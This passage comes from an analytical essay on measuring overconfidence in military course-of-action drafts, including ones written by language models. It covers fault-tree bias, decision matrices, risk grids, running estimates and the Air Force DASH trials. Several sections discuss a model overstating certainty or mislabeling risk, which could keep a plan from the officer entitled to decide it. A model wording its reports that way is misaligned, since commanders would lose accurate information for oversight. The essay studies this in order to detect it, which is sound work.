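| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Slovic and his coauthors describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book written for CIA analysts, reads the same data as showing a much larger effect in non-mechanics. The last column supports Heuer's reading, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less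 biased but still didn't adjust fully. A staff officer who has run an evacuation is therefore probably less likely to overlook a missing branch than a minister who hasn't, but either could still miss one.

These figures concern how people divide up failures, whereas a commander mostly wants to know how likely failure is. A second study by Slovic and colleagues is closer to that question and found that people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely overall that the car would fail to start.

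### Why listing possibilities makes them seem likelier

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis $H$ against an alternative $A$ is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)},$$

where $s$ is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description brings to mind. Splitting a vague description into specific possibilities, which the theory calls *unpacking*, generally increases its support.

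If "COA 1 works" has a support of 9 and "something goes wrong" has a support of 1, the judged chance of success is 9/10, or 90 percent. If "the port closes, the buses don't come or the militia blocks the road" replaces "something goes wrong", and each of these three events has a support of 1, the judged chance falls to 9/12, or 75 percent, although the reader has learned nothing new about the country.

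*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports this effect in doctors. Fifty-nine hospital doctors at Stanford read a short case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which they gave 50 percent on average. The other half had three more named diagnoses on their list, and their estimates for those three and "none of the above" came to 69 percent, though both groups were judging the same set of possibilities. The doctors gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

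Their next test was closer to briefing a single COA. Each of 52 physicians in Tel Aviv estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164. Each physician had a named outcome to think about and only a vague idea of the alternatives. A commander whose staff has described how COA 1 succeeds is in the same position.

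The wording also affected decisions. Medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the case mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20 percent ordered a brain scan, compared with 32 percent when it also named four more serious conditions.

The readers may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram included the causes that mattered, and so treated omitted causes as unimportant. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this by varying the credibility of the story behind the tree, and could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. They attributed most of it to *availability*, meaning how easily causes come to mind, and some to ambiguity about which category a cause belonged in. This finding doesn't quite settle the question for military plans, because a commander has better reason than an experimental subject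 to assume that the staff considered the alternatives.

Support theory predicts that the judged probabilities of two complementary events add up to 100 percent. They nearly did for 149 medical students who judged a patient's chance of surviving (78 percent) or dying (21 percent) in the hospital. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100 percent in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and proposed an extension of the theory. This is a reason not to use the formula to correct a reader's number, but it doesn't undermine the finding that people discount what a list leaves out.

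Unlike a branch in a fault tree, a branch in a plan provides a remedy as well as describing a way to fail, so adding one might lower or raise a reader's confidence. No published study appears to have measured the net effect.

### Three questions for each condition

The proposed procedure below starts from the scorer's existing list of conditions that the plan needs. For each condition, the scorer asks what happens if it fails, when the headquarters would notice, and whether the product contains a branch for that failure.

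| Condition | If it fails | When the headquarters would notice | Branch in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port stays open | Nobody leaves by sea | Within the hour if someone is watching the harbor, otherwise when a ship can't dock | None |
| The buses run | Civilians wait at the assembly points | Before the start if the contract is still unsigned, or on the first morning if drivers stay home | None |
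| The militia stays out of the way | Convoys stop on the road | Possibly only when armed men stop a bus | None |

The question about timing is easy to skip, but a branch is useless if the commander learns too late that it's needed. Suppose aircraft need 12 hours to arrive and 30 hours to move everyone. To meet the 72-hour deadline, the commander has to switch to the airfield by hour 30. If the headquarters learns at hour 40 that the port has closed, the airlift will finish late. NATO suggests recording the earliest and latest times for each decision, and a scorer can check the product for them.

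A headquarters can also overestimate what it would notice. Heuer advises analysts tempted to write "there is no evidence that" something is happening to ask whether they would expect to see evidence if it were. A lack of reports about the militia is reassuring only if someone is on the road to see it and report. Heuer also recommends naming in advance the developments that would change the assessment, partly because this makes them harder to explain away later.

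"Use the airfield if necessary" shouldn't get full credit as a branch, because it omits the warning signs and preparations that NATO's sample matrix lists. The scorer also shouldn't count *sequels*, which are plans for what to do after the current phase, as branches. A plan for housing the evacuees abroad, for example, doesn't help if the port closes.

### Finding branches that the draft lacks

A scorer who works only from the plan's stated conditions will miss some failures, so it helps to compare the draft with two other lists.

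One check is an expert list. Before anyone reads the draft, planners who know the packet list the branches a good product should contain, much as experts did for MA-Bench, where models scored low on decision points. Given the fault-tree result, the order matters because planners who read the draft first would start from a shortened list.

The other list comes from an imagined-failure exercise, often called a *premortem*. The organizer tells the planners that the operation has failed: "It is hour 72, and 800 civilians are still ashore. Write down what happened." Each planner writes alone for ten minutes, and then the group combines the answers and works out which branch would have helped in each case. Planners are no longer prompted to defend the plan, and they have to name specific causes of failure. If availability is the main reason for missing branches, the exercise should help.

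Checking for missing branches may not always help. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), written for the Pentagon agency that funded the fault-tree research, describes two tasks in which people tried to list every example they could remember before estimating the size of a category. Listing improved their estimates in one task and made no difference in the other. The report warns that the technique could increase confidence without improving performance.

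Imagining failures can also make them seem too likely. Slovic and his coauthors point out that merely discussing a remote hazard may raise its perceived risk, whatever the evidence, citing the early debate about recombinant DNA. Planners should therefore use the exercise to find branches, and somebody who didn't take part should estimate the probabilities. Asking for counts out of 100 instead of probabilities might reduce the distortion a little, since Tversky and Koehler found weaker unpacking effects for frequencies. But the students with the shortened trees already answered in counts out of 100.

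### Estimating what nobody listed

Two lists made separately can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. Using this method on the branches of a military plan is a proposal that no published study appears to have tested.

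Suppose that planners find 12 branches, a language model working separately finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The model found half of the planners' branches. If it finds half of all branches, its 10 imply that there are 20:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20 .$$

The two lists together contain $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different branches, so about 4 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. If the scorer counts "use the airfield" and "request military airlift" as one branch, the overlap rises from 6 to 7 and the estimated total falls to about 17. If the overlap is 5, the estimated total is 24. Even if every assumption holds, the standard error is about 3 branches.

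More seriously, the calculation assumes that finding a branch on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Planners and models will probably overlook many of the same things, because they read the same packet and the model learned from doctrine and histories that the planners also know. Vivid dangers are also easier for anyone to think of. In Slovic and his coauthors' studies, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Both lists for the evacuation will surely include a militia attack, and both might omit a dispute over exit papers that holds up every bus.

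Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 30 branches, of which 10 are obvious and 20 are obscure. Each list includes an obvious branch 80 percent of the time and an obscure one 10 percent of the time. On average, each list then has 10 branches and they share 6.6, so the estimate is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{6.6} \approx 15,$$

half the true number. The large overlap looks like a sign that the lists are nearly complete, but it arises because both found the easy ones.

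Padding has the opposite effect. If the model adds ten absurd branches, such as a plan for a meteorite, and the overlap stays at 6, the estimate doubles to 40. Before counting, a planner should delete any branch whose trigger is implausible or wouldn't change the plan. The scorer can then report the estimate as "probably at least 4 more". The two lists shouldn't come from copies of the same model, and the model that wrote the draft is a poor choice for either list because it is likely to repeat its own omissions.

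### How much a branch adds

The packet supported a 0.544 chance that all three of COA 1's conditions would hold, so the chance that at least one fails is 0.456. Suppose the headquarters prepares an airlift that would rescue the mission in half of those failures. The chance of getting everyone out becomes

$$0.544 + 0.456 \times 0.5 = 0.772 .$$

Adding a good branch can therefore justify some of the readers' excess confidence. Readers of the draft inferred a 90 percent chance of success, which was 36 points too high for the plan as written and would be 13 points too high with the airlift. For 90 percent to be correct, the airlift would have to succeed in about 78 percent of the cases where the original plan fails.

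The figure of 0.772 applies to the statement that 2,000 civilians will be out within 72 hours by any route. The draft's statement is narrower, that 2,000 civilians will be moved by sea, and an airlift can't make that true. Readers should judge the two statements separately.

The "half" also needs justification, because an airlift helps much more with some failures than with others. The chances below come from the earlier estimates for the port, the buses and the militia, but the rescue rates are invented.

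| First condition to fail | Chance | Share of cases the airlift rescues | Added chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port closes | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| The buses don't run | 0.170 | 0.30 | 0.051 |
| The militia interferes | 0.136 | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| Total | 0.456 | About half | 0.225 |

The airlift does little about the buses, because the civilians still have to reach the airfield. Army trucks might be a better second branch than more aircraft. If the only road to the airfield also runs through the militia's area, the rescue rate in the third row should be much lower. Slovic and his coauthors call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one event disables systems that were supposed to be independent. In their example, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the control cables ran too close together.

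### What a short product can leave out

Readers don't want a commander's estimate with 16 branches. Heuer observed that discussing alternatives makes reports longer, and that many analysts think it makes them less persuasive, while some fear the reader will seize on a rejected option. Heuer still thought alternatives belonged in any assessment. In a short product, one sentence may be enough: "If the port closes, we switch to the airfield; the decision is needed by hour 30, and Annex C has the plan."

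It seems reasonable to leave out a branch if the failure is very unlikely, if it would do little harm, or if the headquarters would notice it in time to plan a response. A subordinate unit's order can also omit branches that the unit has no part in. A product that a commander will use to choose between COAs shouldn't omit a failure that would end one of them.

Counting branches would encourage a model to pad its drafts, and models produce long lists very easily. It is better to weight each failure by its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $c_i$, and to calculate

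$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i p_i c_i b_i}{\sum_i p_i c_i},$$

where $b_i$ runs from 0 for no branch to 1 for a branch with a warning sign, a decision time and the means to carry it out. This formula is also a proposal.

Suppose planners rate consequences from 0 to 100. They give the militia 100 because civilians could die, the port 60, and the buses 40 because the headquarters would notice the problem before anyone was on the road. Multiplying these ratings by the probabilities above gives weights of 13.6, 9.0 and 6.8. The planners also list ten nuisances, such as a broken generator on the pier, each with a 5 percent chance and a consequence of 1, for a combined weight of 0.5. A draft with branches only for the ten nuisances covers 77 percent of the list by count but less than 2 percent by weight, while a draft with only a full branch for the port covers 8 percent by count and 30 percent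 by weight.

The planners should set the list and the weights before they see any draft, and use the same ones for every draft. They should estimate the probability of a broad failure first, then divide it into specific causes. In the fault-tree research, people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two branches, so a planner who estimated "mines in the channel" and "a wreck in the channel" separately might give the port's closure more weight than one who first estimated how likely the port was to close.

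## Reading the certainty in comparison tables and risk levels

The evacuation draft's claim that "COA 1 is the lowest-risk option" can't be checked against an outcome, because it compares COA 1 with plans that nobody will carry out. Staffs usually support such a claim with a table of scores or a risk level. These look more like measurements, but they also come from judgment.

### How a decision matrix produces a recommendation

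In a *decision matrix*, the staff list the criteria for a good COA, give each criterion a weight for its importance, and score every COA on every criterion. They multiply each score by its weight, add up the results, and usually recommend the COA with the highest total. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the score of COA $j$ on it, the total is

$$T_j = \sum_i w_i s_{ij}.$$

Suppose the evacuation has a second option, COA 2, which uses a more distant port outside the militia's area. It is slower and harder to organize than COA 1, but safer. Scores run from 1 to 3, and higher is better.

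| Criterion | Weight | COA 1 | COA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 15 | 13 |

COA 1 appears to have a clear lead. But if the weights for speed, safety and simplicity are 2, 3 and 1, the two COAs tie at 14, and if they are 1, 3 and 1, COA 1 loses by 11 to 12. Nobody has learned anything new about the ports or the militia. Subtracting one total from the other shows why the result changes:

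$$T_1 - T_2 = w_{\text{speed}} - w_{\text{safety}} + w_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

COA 1 leads only when speed and simplicity together matter more than safety. Whether they do is for the commander to decide, but presenting the score as "15 to 13" makes it look as if the staff's arithmetic had settled the question.

The scores are also less exact than they look. If the staff started with the grades good, medium and bad, turning them into 3, 2 and 1 assumes that medium is exactly halfway between the other two. With weights of 2, 3 and 1, that assumption produces the tie. If good is worth 4, medium 3 and bad 1, COA 1 wins by 20 to 19. If medium is worth 2 instead, COA 2 wins by 17 to 16.

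A score can also depend on an unstated assumption. COA 1 earns its 3 for speed only if the port stays open, the buses run and the militia stays away, and the packet supports about a 54 percent chance of all three. Suppose COA 1 deserves a 1 for speed if any of these conditions fails. Its average speed score is then $0.544 \times 3 + 0.456 \times 1 = 2.09$, and its total under the original weights falls from 15 to about 12.3, below COA 2's 13. A two-point lead can therefore depend entirely on conditions that aren't in the table. This doesn't show that COA 2 is better, because its scores need the same discount.

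### How often the recommendation survives

A scorer can turn this sensitivity into a number by listing the weights and scores that a reasonable staff might have used and calculating the share under which the recommended COA still leads:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{combinations in which the recommended COA has the highest total}}{\text{all reasonable combinations}}.$$

For the evacuation, suppose each weight can be 1, 2 or 3, which gives 27 combinations. COA 1 leads in 23 of them, ties in 3 and loses in 1. Ties don't count as survival, so its survival is 85 percent.

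To allow for doubtful scores, the scorer can also change one score at a time by one point, staying within the scale. Nine such changes are possible, so the scorer has ten sets of scores, including the original, to combine with each set of weights.

| Weights allowed | COA 1 leads, scores fixed | COA 1 leads, one score may be off by a point |
|---|---|---|
| Any from 1 to 3 | 85% (23 of 27) | 65% (176 of 270) |
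| Speed has the highest weight | 100% (5 of 5) | 82% (41 of 50) |
| Safety has the highest weight | 20% (1 of 5) | 38% (19 of 50) |

If the commander has said that civilians' safety comes first, 85 percent is the wrong figure to report, because it averages over all weights and most of those combinations contradict that guidance. The scorer should therefore decide which weights are reasonable, preferably from the commander's written guidance, before calculating anything.

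Survival counts all combinations as equally plausible and ignores criteria that the staff left out, so it is not the probability that COA 1 is the best plan. It can also be high because the alternatives were weak. Brender (2025), a retired Army major who taught planning, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs are used to producing the COA they were told to produce "with two throwaways", and a recommended COA will survive nearly any weights against those.

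### Risk levels and the numbers behind them

A *risk level* combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. Planners using the U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021) choose one of five words for probability and one of four for severity, then read the level from a grid.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
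| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The probability word "frequent" means about one harmful event in 500 exposures to the hazard without proper controls, and "likely" means about one in 1,000. The other probability words have only descriptions, such as "remotely possible" for "seldom".

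This is very different from ordinary usage. In the survey that Liu and Cohan reproduced, the median respondent took "likely" to mean 70 percent. Suppose a draft rates a militia attack on the buses as "likely" in the Army's sense, and the evacuation takes 50 bus trips. If each trip is a separate exposure, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05 .$$

A commander who reads "likely" in the everyday sense will be far too worried. The result also depends on what counts as an exposure. If each of the 2,000 civilians counted as one exposure, the same formula would give 86 percent, though civilians on the same bus are hardly independent. A scorer can convert "likely" into a probability only if the draft makes clear what the exposures are.

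The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology* (2023), numbered CJCSM 3105.01B, is easier to use for scoring because it gives a range of probabilities for each of four terms: very likely, likely, unlikely and very unlikely. The ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower, so that assessors save those terms for events they are surer about. None of the four terms stands for a probability of zero. A 2026 edition has replaced this one, and the person responsible for a risk can define the levels for a particular process, so the scorer needs the table that applied when the staff wrote the product.

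Suppose that table defines "very unlikely" as below 20 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 50 percent. If a draft calls the failure of COA 1 "very unlikely", it implies a probability of success above 80 percent. The packet supports only 54 percent, so the scorer can tell without a reader panel that the draft is overconfident by more than 26 percentage points. If the draft calls failure "unlikely", the word fits the evidence. A panel can still test whether readers remember the table. They may well confuse it with another one, such as the scale for acquisition programs in MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit*, where "likely" means 61 to 90 percent.

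Direct scoring works for the probability word but not for the risk level. In the Army's grid, an "unlikely" event that would kill someone counts as a medium risk. The U.S. Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) reprints a Defense Department grid that gives a similar pair, death and "unlikely to occur in time", a code of 4 out of 5, labeled "minor". The manuals define "unlikely" differently, so neither label is necessarily wrong, but a reader can't convert "medium risk" alone back into a probability.

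### What a risk level leaves out

One risk level can cover very different dangers. In the 2023 joint manual, a very likely event with minor consequences is a moderate risk, and so is a very unlikely event with extreme consequences. Suppose one hazard has a 90 percent chance of injuring one person and another has a 10 percent chance of killing 100. The expected harm is 0.9 injuries from the first and 10 deaths from the second, yet both could carry the same label. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell assessors to report the probability and the consequence along with the level. The 2026 edition also allows "low" for the very likely, minor event, so the same danger could be labeled moderate under one edition and low under the other.

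Risk levels also don't show how separate risks add up. None of the planners' estimates for the port, the buses and the militia put the chance of failure above 20 percent. If "very unlikely" covered everything up to 20 percent, a model could correctly apply it to all three, and the chance of at least one failure would still be 46 percent. The Army sets a mission's overall level at least as high as its worst single hazard, and lets the commander raise it when many smaller hazards combine. But somebody has to notice that the hazards combine, and three reassuring rows in a table give them little reason to check.

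*Risk Hindered Decision Making*, a 2022 article in The Strategy Bridge, objects to the whole framework, though more to its concepts than to the grid. It argues that the joint manual of the time could be cut from 49 pages to a single maxim, "Accept no unnecessary risk", and treats the manual's categories "risk to mission" and "risk to force" as outdated or fallacious. NDU Press (2023), the National Defense University's publisher, carried a narrower complaint that the guidance the joint method replaced considered risk only from the viewpoint of the commander who assessed it. This matters for scoring because two headquarters can give the same event different risk levels while agreeing on the facts.

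Defenders can reply that a risk level was never meant as a forecast. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis* (2016), an earlier edition of the joint manual, most quantification "serves to bound, not measure risk", and the purpose is to help a decision-maker judge how much risk is acceptable. The 2023 edition recommends picturing a risk on the grid as an ellipse instead of a precise point. The Army likewise ranks competence, experience and lessons learned above "any set of alphanumeric codes".

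The 2016 edition includes an example of a good discussion of risk. In a 2013 letter to the Senate, General Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assessed five military options in Syria, making claims specific enough for a senator to dispute. He wrote that the option of controlling chemical weapons would involve hundreds of aircraft and ships and thousands of ground troops, cost over a billion dollars a month, and control "some, but not all" of the weapons.

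The reply is persuasive when a level comes with this kind of detail, or when the people who assigned it are in the room. It is weaker when a commander reads a model's table alone. Levels also affect who makes the decision, whether or not anyone discusses them. If the available controls can't bring a risk down to a level the commander is allowed to accept, the Army requires the commander to pass the decision up the chain. A model that writes "medium" where the evidence supports "high" could therefore keep a plan from reaching the officer who should decide on it.

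The 2023 joint manual has a sentence pattern that avoids most of these problems. It gives the probability word, the harmful event, the period, the source of the threat, the consequence and the risk level. For the evacuation, a staff might write: "It is unlikely that the militia will block the road in the next 72 hours, but if it does, the consequence will be major, because convoys of civilians will be stranded. This poses a significant risk to the evacuation." A scorer can put the first part into the template for statements because it already gives the event and deadline.

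### Checking a table that a model wrote

The checks below are proposals, and a headquarters can carry them out with the packet and the model that wrote the draft.

The staff can test a comparison table by having the model compare the COAs 20 times from the same packet, much as in repeated sampling for confidence. If COA 1 wins 12 times, a flat recommendation overstates how settled the model's ranking is. The staff can then fix the criteria and weights and repeat the 20 runs. If COA 1 now wins 19 times, most of the variation came from the criteria and weights, which the commander can settle. If it still wins only 12, the scores are unstable, and the staff should go back to the evidence. Some runs should also swap the names and order of the COAs, because neither should affect which plan wins. These checks only measure whether the ranking is stable, and a stable ranking can still be wrong.

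A model that writes the whole product at once can pick criteria that suit a COA it has already chosen. The U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, an article on the Army's decision-making process, has the staff write the criteria during mission analysis, before they develop any COAs, and draw them from the same risks as the initial risk estimate. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) follows the same order, with sample criteria under mission analysis and a sample decision matrix under COA comparison. A reader can test the model's criteria by giving it a packet with the COAs removed, asking for criteria, and comparing them with those in the table.

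Overlapping criteria can change the result of a comparison by counting the same quality twice. With weights of 1, 3 and 1, COA 1 loses by one point. Adding "responsiveness" with a weight of 1 and the same scores as speed turns that loss into a 14–14 tie.

Readers can compare the wording of a recommendation with the margin in the table. "COA 1 is clearly superior" is too strong for a lead that disappears when speed and safety swap weights. "COA 1 is the lowest-risk option" is worse, because the table gives COA 1 the lower score for safety. The model may have turned "highest total" into "lowest risk", which is a different claim. An accurate sentence would be "We recommend COA 1 if speed and simplicity together matter more than safety, and COA 2 if safety matters more than the two combined."

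*"Low risk" can mean the risk before or after mitigation, so it helps to ask which.* The *initial* risk is the level without controls (measures meant to reduce the risk), and the *residual* risk is the level with them. The Army notes that controls can lower a risk by several levels, but that the residual level is valid only if forces carry out the controls. The U.S. Navy recommends comparing the two levels to see how heavily a plan relies on its controls, and asking whether each control has a backup.

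In a model's draft, "low risk" may therefore contain an unstated assumption. Suppose the militia has a 20 percent chance of interfering with unescorted buses and a 5 percent chance with an escort, and the packet supports only a 60 percent chance that an escort will be available. The chance of interference is

$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.11,$$

more than twice the figure behind the residual rating. If the draft gives only one level, the scorer should ask for both, and add the escort to the list of conditions that the plan needs.

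## Finding out whether the statements were right

Checking whether a draft was overconfident requires comparing the probabilities inferred from it with what happened. This is hard to do for plans because a headquarters that compares three COAs carries out one at most, and none if the crisis passes. If the commander in the evacuation example chooses COA 2, only one of the draft's four statements can be scored, the claim that the port was open.

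People may disagree about how to score a COA that the commander chooses but the force later abandons. If the force abandons it because something the plan needed has failed, the statement about 2,000 civilians is false. Suppose the force starts COA 1, but the port closes on the second day and everyone goes to the airfield instead. Excluding the statement because the force never really carried out COA 1 would excuse the kind of failure the scorer is looking for. If the force stops for an unrelated reason, such as a ceasefire that makes the evacuation unnecessary, the scorer should leave the statement out.

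The COAs that get tested are also a biased sample, because commanders tend to choose the ones that sound best. Suppose three COAs each have a 60 percent chance of success, and the wording of each is equally likely to leave readers at 50, 60 or 70 percent. The drafts are right on average. But at least one of the three reaches 70 percent in 19 of the 27 possible combinations, so if the commander always picks the most promising one, its average reading is

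$$\frac{19 \times 0.70 + 7 \times 0.60 + 1 \times 0.50}{27} \approx 0.67 .$$

The tested COAs look about 7 points overconfident, although the drafts as a group are not. This gap matters to the commander, who acts on the chosen COA, but it doesn't measure how overconfident the model's drafts usually are.

A scorer who needs more outcomes has to find them elsewhere.

| Source of outcomes | What it can show | How it can mislead |
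|---|---|---|
| Short-term statements in running estimates | Whether the wording matched real events over hours or days | Short-range statements are easier than claims about a whole operation |
| Exercises | How a COA fares against people who react to it | The organizers decide what goes wrong |
| Repeated simulation | How often each COA works, including those nobody chose | The result depends on the designers' assumptions, especially about the enemy |
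| Historical cases | How real operations ended | The model may already know the ending |
| Expert ratings | Whether a COA looks workable | Experts may miss a flaw that appears only when someone tries the plan |

### Starting with running estimates

Running estimates are the best place to start checking statements. A logistics section writes statements such as "the coast road is passable" or "fuel will reach the assembly area by 18:00", and someone can check them the same day, whichever COA the commander prefers. If the section updates its estimate twice a day and each version has ten such statements, it produces 140 in a week, whereas a headquarters might carry out only a few COAs in a year.

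Models may soon write plenty of estimates to score. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, call the running estimate the basic unit of staff work and recommend starting with it when deciding where AI can help a staff most.

The 140 statements provide less evidence than 140 independent tests would. If "the port is open" appears in 14 versions during a week when the port never closes, that is closer to one test than to 14. A model can also be reliable about the next six hours but overconfident about a 72-hour plan that needs several things to go right. Running estimates are good evidence about how a model words its statements, but weaker evidence about its COAs.

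The headquarters should save the model's unedited text for each version, along with the time, the packet as it then stood, the model and prompt, and any changes officers made before release. Without the unedited text, a scorer can't tell whether the certainty came from the model or an officer. The scorer then picks events with a fixed time and tracks the statements about them from one version to the next. "Ships can dock tomorrow" refers to a different event each day, so the statement should name the day and hour.

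Here is an invented log for the statement "Evacuation ships can dock at 18:00 on Wednesday".

| Version | New evidence | Wording | Inferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | One report, two days old, that the port is open | "The port is open" | 0.90 |
| Monday 18:00 | The harbor master confirms that ships are docking | "The port is open" | 0.90 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | Tug crews threaten to strike | "The port is open" | 0.90 |
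| Tuesday 18:00 | The crews walk out and the port closes | "The port is closed" | 0.10 |

The last version is fine, but the earlier wording didn't adjust when the evidence got stronger or weaker. To measure this, someone who hasn't seen the estimates can mark each new piece of evidence as strengthening, weakening or irrelevant. The scorer then counts how often the inferred probability moved in the same direction. In this log, it did for one change out of three. The check resembles deleting a report from the packet, but it uses real changes and doesn't require rerunning the model.

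A log can also reveal overconfidence before any outcome is known. If $p_t$ is a well-calibrated probability for an event and $p_{t+1}$ is the next version's probability for the same event, then

$$E[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{what the staff knew at time } t\,] = p_t .$$

New evidence may raise or lower any single probability, but the staff shouldn't be able to predict which, so the changes should average about zero over many statements. Suppose 60 statements average 0.90 in the first version and 0.80 a day later. The first version was about 10 points too confident if the later numbers are calibrated, and more than that if they are also too high. A model that never changes its wording would pass this check, so the scorer also needs the check on direction.

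The scorer should follow each statement to its deadline, even if later estimates drop it. If a model writes "the militia will not interfere" on Monday and doesn't mention the militia on Tuesday, the omission can hide an error in Monday's statement.

These checks are proposals, and nobody appears to have published such a log for model-written estimates.

### What the Air Force trials measured

The US Air Force has compared machine-made options with human-made ones in a series of two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, mostly from private companies, build planning tools that military personnel try in a simulated battle. After the first trial in 2025, an Air Force colonel described the tools' errors as "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’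 in Air Force experiment*.

The second trial, in July 2025, involved matching weapons to targets. The tools produced ten COAs in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quoted Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, as saying that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a target under cloud. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more favorable account, reporting that the software's accuracy matched that of humans and that, in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations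 from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

The figures that people quote come from the third trial, in September 2025. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, 97 percent of the best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' COAs. The article doesn't give the number of COAs behind these percentages.

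The comparison favored that tool. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund explained that the tool's developers had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative documents so that the software could use them. The humans were mostly trained in air operations. They were deliberately put under stress and had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems that also involved space, cyber and naval forces. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. The trial is good evidence that well-prepared software can beat hurried people on new material, but poor evidence about a chatbot that receives a messy packet.

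It isn't clear which tools used language models, because the Air Force did not name the companies and Henley doesn't identify the technology behind each tool. Ohlund reported no hallucinations in the third trial but warned about language models that don't know military jargon, which hints that some of the tools used them. But in the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which sounds more like conventional software searching through combinations of aircraft and weapons. The reports therefore don't support quoting the 97 percent, or the errors in the second trial, as a result for language models.

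The bigger limitation for measuring implied certainty is that the published results cover viability, not stated confidence. As Richards and Arrington explain, a plan is viable, roughly, if it could work within limits such as fuel and the forces available. A viable plan can still fail, and a viability rate doesn't show whether the tool warned anyone about its bad options.

Suppose two tools each produce 100 options, of which 70 are workable, so both have a viability of 70 percent. The first tool uses similar wording for all of its options, and readers come away 90 percent sure of each one. The second leaves readers 90 percent sure of 60 options, of which 54 are workable, and 40 percent sure of the other 40, of which 16 are workable. A commander who picks an option from the first tool has a 30 percent chance of getting a bad one and cannot tell from the wording which ones are bad. With the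 second tool, the commander can pick from the 60 and cut that chance to 10 percent.

The tools in the second trial ranked their options and often gave reasons for the ranking, which made battle managers more confident, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). That confidence was justified only if the options at the top were workable more often than those at the bottom, and the published figures don't cover this. Future trials could collect the missing data with little extra work by having a few readers write down the probability that each option is workable before the evaluators judge it.

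The 2026 trials have not yet filled the gap. In May, the Air Force linked several tools, including some that generated COAs. Its analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, and the article gives no viability rate. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later trial, mentions measurements of how the process ran but gives no figures for viability or confidence.

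### Fighting the plan in a simulation

A simulation can repeatedly test a COA, even one that no commander chose. In *COA-GPT*, an early example with a language model, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a mission, the terrain, a list of forces and excerpts from doctrine, and had it assign one command to every friendly unit. They then simulated each COA in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which an armored task force has to cross a river and seize an objective.

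Each version of the system generated five COAs, and each COA was run ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier methods based on reinforcement learning. With feedback, the best version scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert. It also lost more friendly units than the other methods, perhaps because its units kept following their first command while the other players could keep adjusting their commands.

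The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one COA are nearly repeats, and the 50 runs provide about as much evidence as five runs, one per plan. The enemy followed a script, moving to fixed positions and firing at whatever came within range. Units earned points for crossing bridges and destroying enemies and lost points for retreating and for casualties, but the published rules give no points for seizing the objective. A COA could therefore score well even if the statement "this COA seizes the objective" was false.

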